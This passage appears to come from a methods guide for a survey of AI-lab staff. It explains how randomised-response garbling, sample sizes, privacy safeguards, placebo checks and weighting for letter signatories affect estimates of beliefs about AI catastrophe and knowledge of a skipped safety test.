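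If three-quarters of those invited answer, 480 people get direct questions and 720 get hard garbling. If 30 per cent truly believe the catastrophe statement, the margin of error is about 4 points for direct questions and 5 for hard garbling. A gap of more than about 7 points between the two groups would be hard to attribute to chance. The gap would exceed this threshold nearly nine times in ten if a third of believers deny their belief when asked directly, but about a third of the time if only a sixth do. Weighting labs of very different sizes would make all these figures somewhat worse.

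The skipped test is harder to measure. If 2 per cent of staff know of a case, the garbled estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so it could detect a share of 10 per cent but couldn't distinguish 2 per cent from 4.

Besides setting a minimum group size, the researchers should check that no combination of published figures reveals the figure for a smaller group. For example, if they published one figure for all staff and another for everyone outside the safety teams, anyone could use subtraction to work out the safety teams' figure. A random sample would contain too few safety staff to report separately, so the issuer should invite more of them, and the researchers should give each of their answers less weight in the overall figure.

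### How to read the results

| Result | Likely explanation | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Garbling gives a clearly higher figure for catastrophe, and both checks look normal | Some believers deny their belief when asked directly | The garbled figure as the main estimate |
| Garbling gives a clearly lower figure, and both checks look normal | Some people claim a belief they don't hold when asked directly | The garbled figure, with safety staff shown separately if there are enough |
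| The two figures are close | Deniability made no large difference | Both figures, with no claim that everyone was honest |
| More than about 4 per cent appear to have had a transplant under garbling, but almost nobody does when asked directly | Careless answers or faulty software | A corrected figure for catastrophe, but no garbled figure for the skipped test |
| Transplants look common under both kinds of question | Jokers, impostors or people rushing | The failed check, and no substantive findings |
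| The two groups differ by more than about 6 points on signing the letter | Garbling confused people, or the software failed | The direct figures only |
| The groups agree about the letter but differ from the issuer's count | Signatories were more or less likely to answer | Weighted figures and the range allowing for nonresponse |

*All comparisons are subject to chance, and a survey may produce several of these results at once.*

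If the placebo estimate is 4 per cent, about 8 per cent of people are probably answering at random. The catastrophe figure might need only a small correction for this, but a true rate of 2 per cent for the skipped test would be estimated at nearly 6 per cent.

Similar figures from the two kinds of question would be the hardest result to interpret, and would not justify a headline such as "AI staff have nothing to hide." People may have answered both kinds honestly, or they may have distrusted the software or slanted their answers to help the company in both cases. Over-reporting in one team may also have offset under-reporting in another, which comparing safety staff with everyone else might reveal.

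Respondents cannot refuse a "yes" that the software records, so the garbled estimate would average zero even if everyone said "no". An estimate clearly below zero would therefore point to a fault in the software, whereas it meant something different in the Swiss student survey.

The item about the letter is more useful when fewer people answer the survey. Suppose 160 of the 1,600 people invited are on the public list of signatories, and 96 of the 320 who reply are signatories. If 60 per cent of those signatories and 17 per cent of the other respondents hold the belief about catastrophe, the raw figure is 30 per cent. Weighting signatories back to a tenth of the sample reduces it to 21 per cent. This still assumes that the non-signatories who replied resemble those who didn't. Because of that assumption, and because only a fifth of the people invited replied, the researchers should report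 the weighted figure alongside the full range of figures possible given nonresponse.
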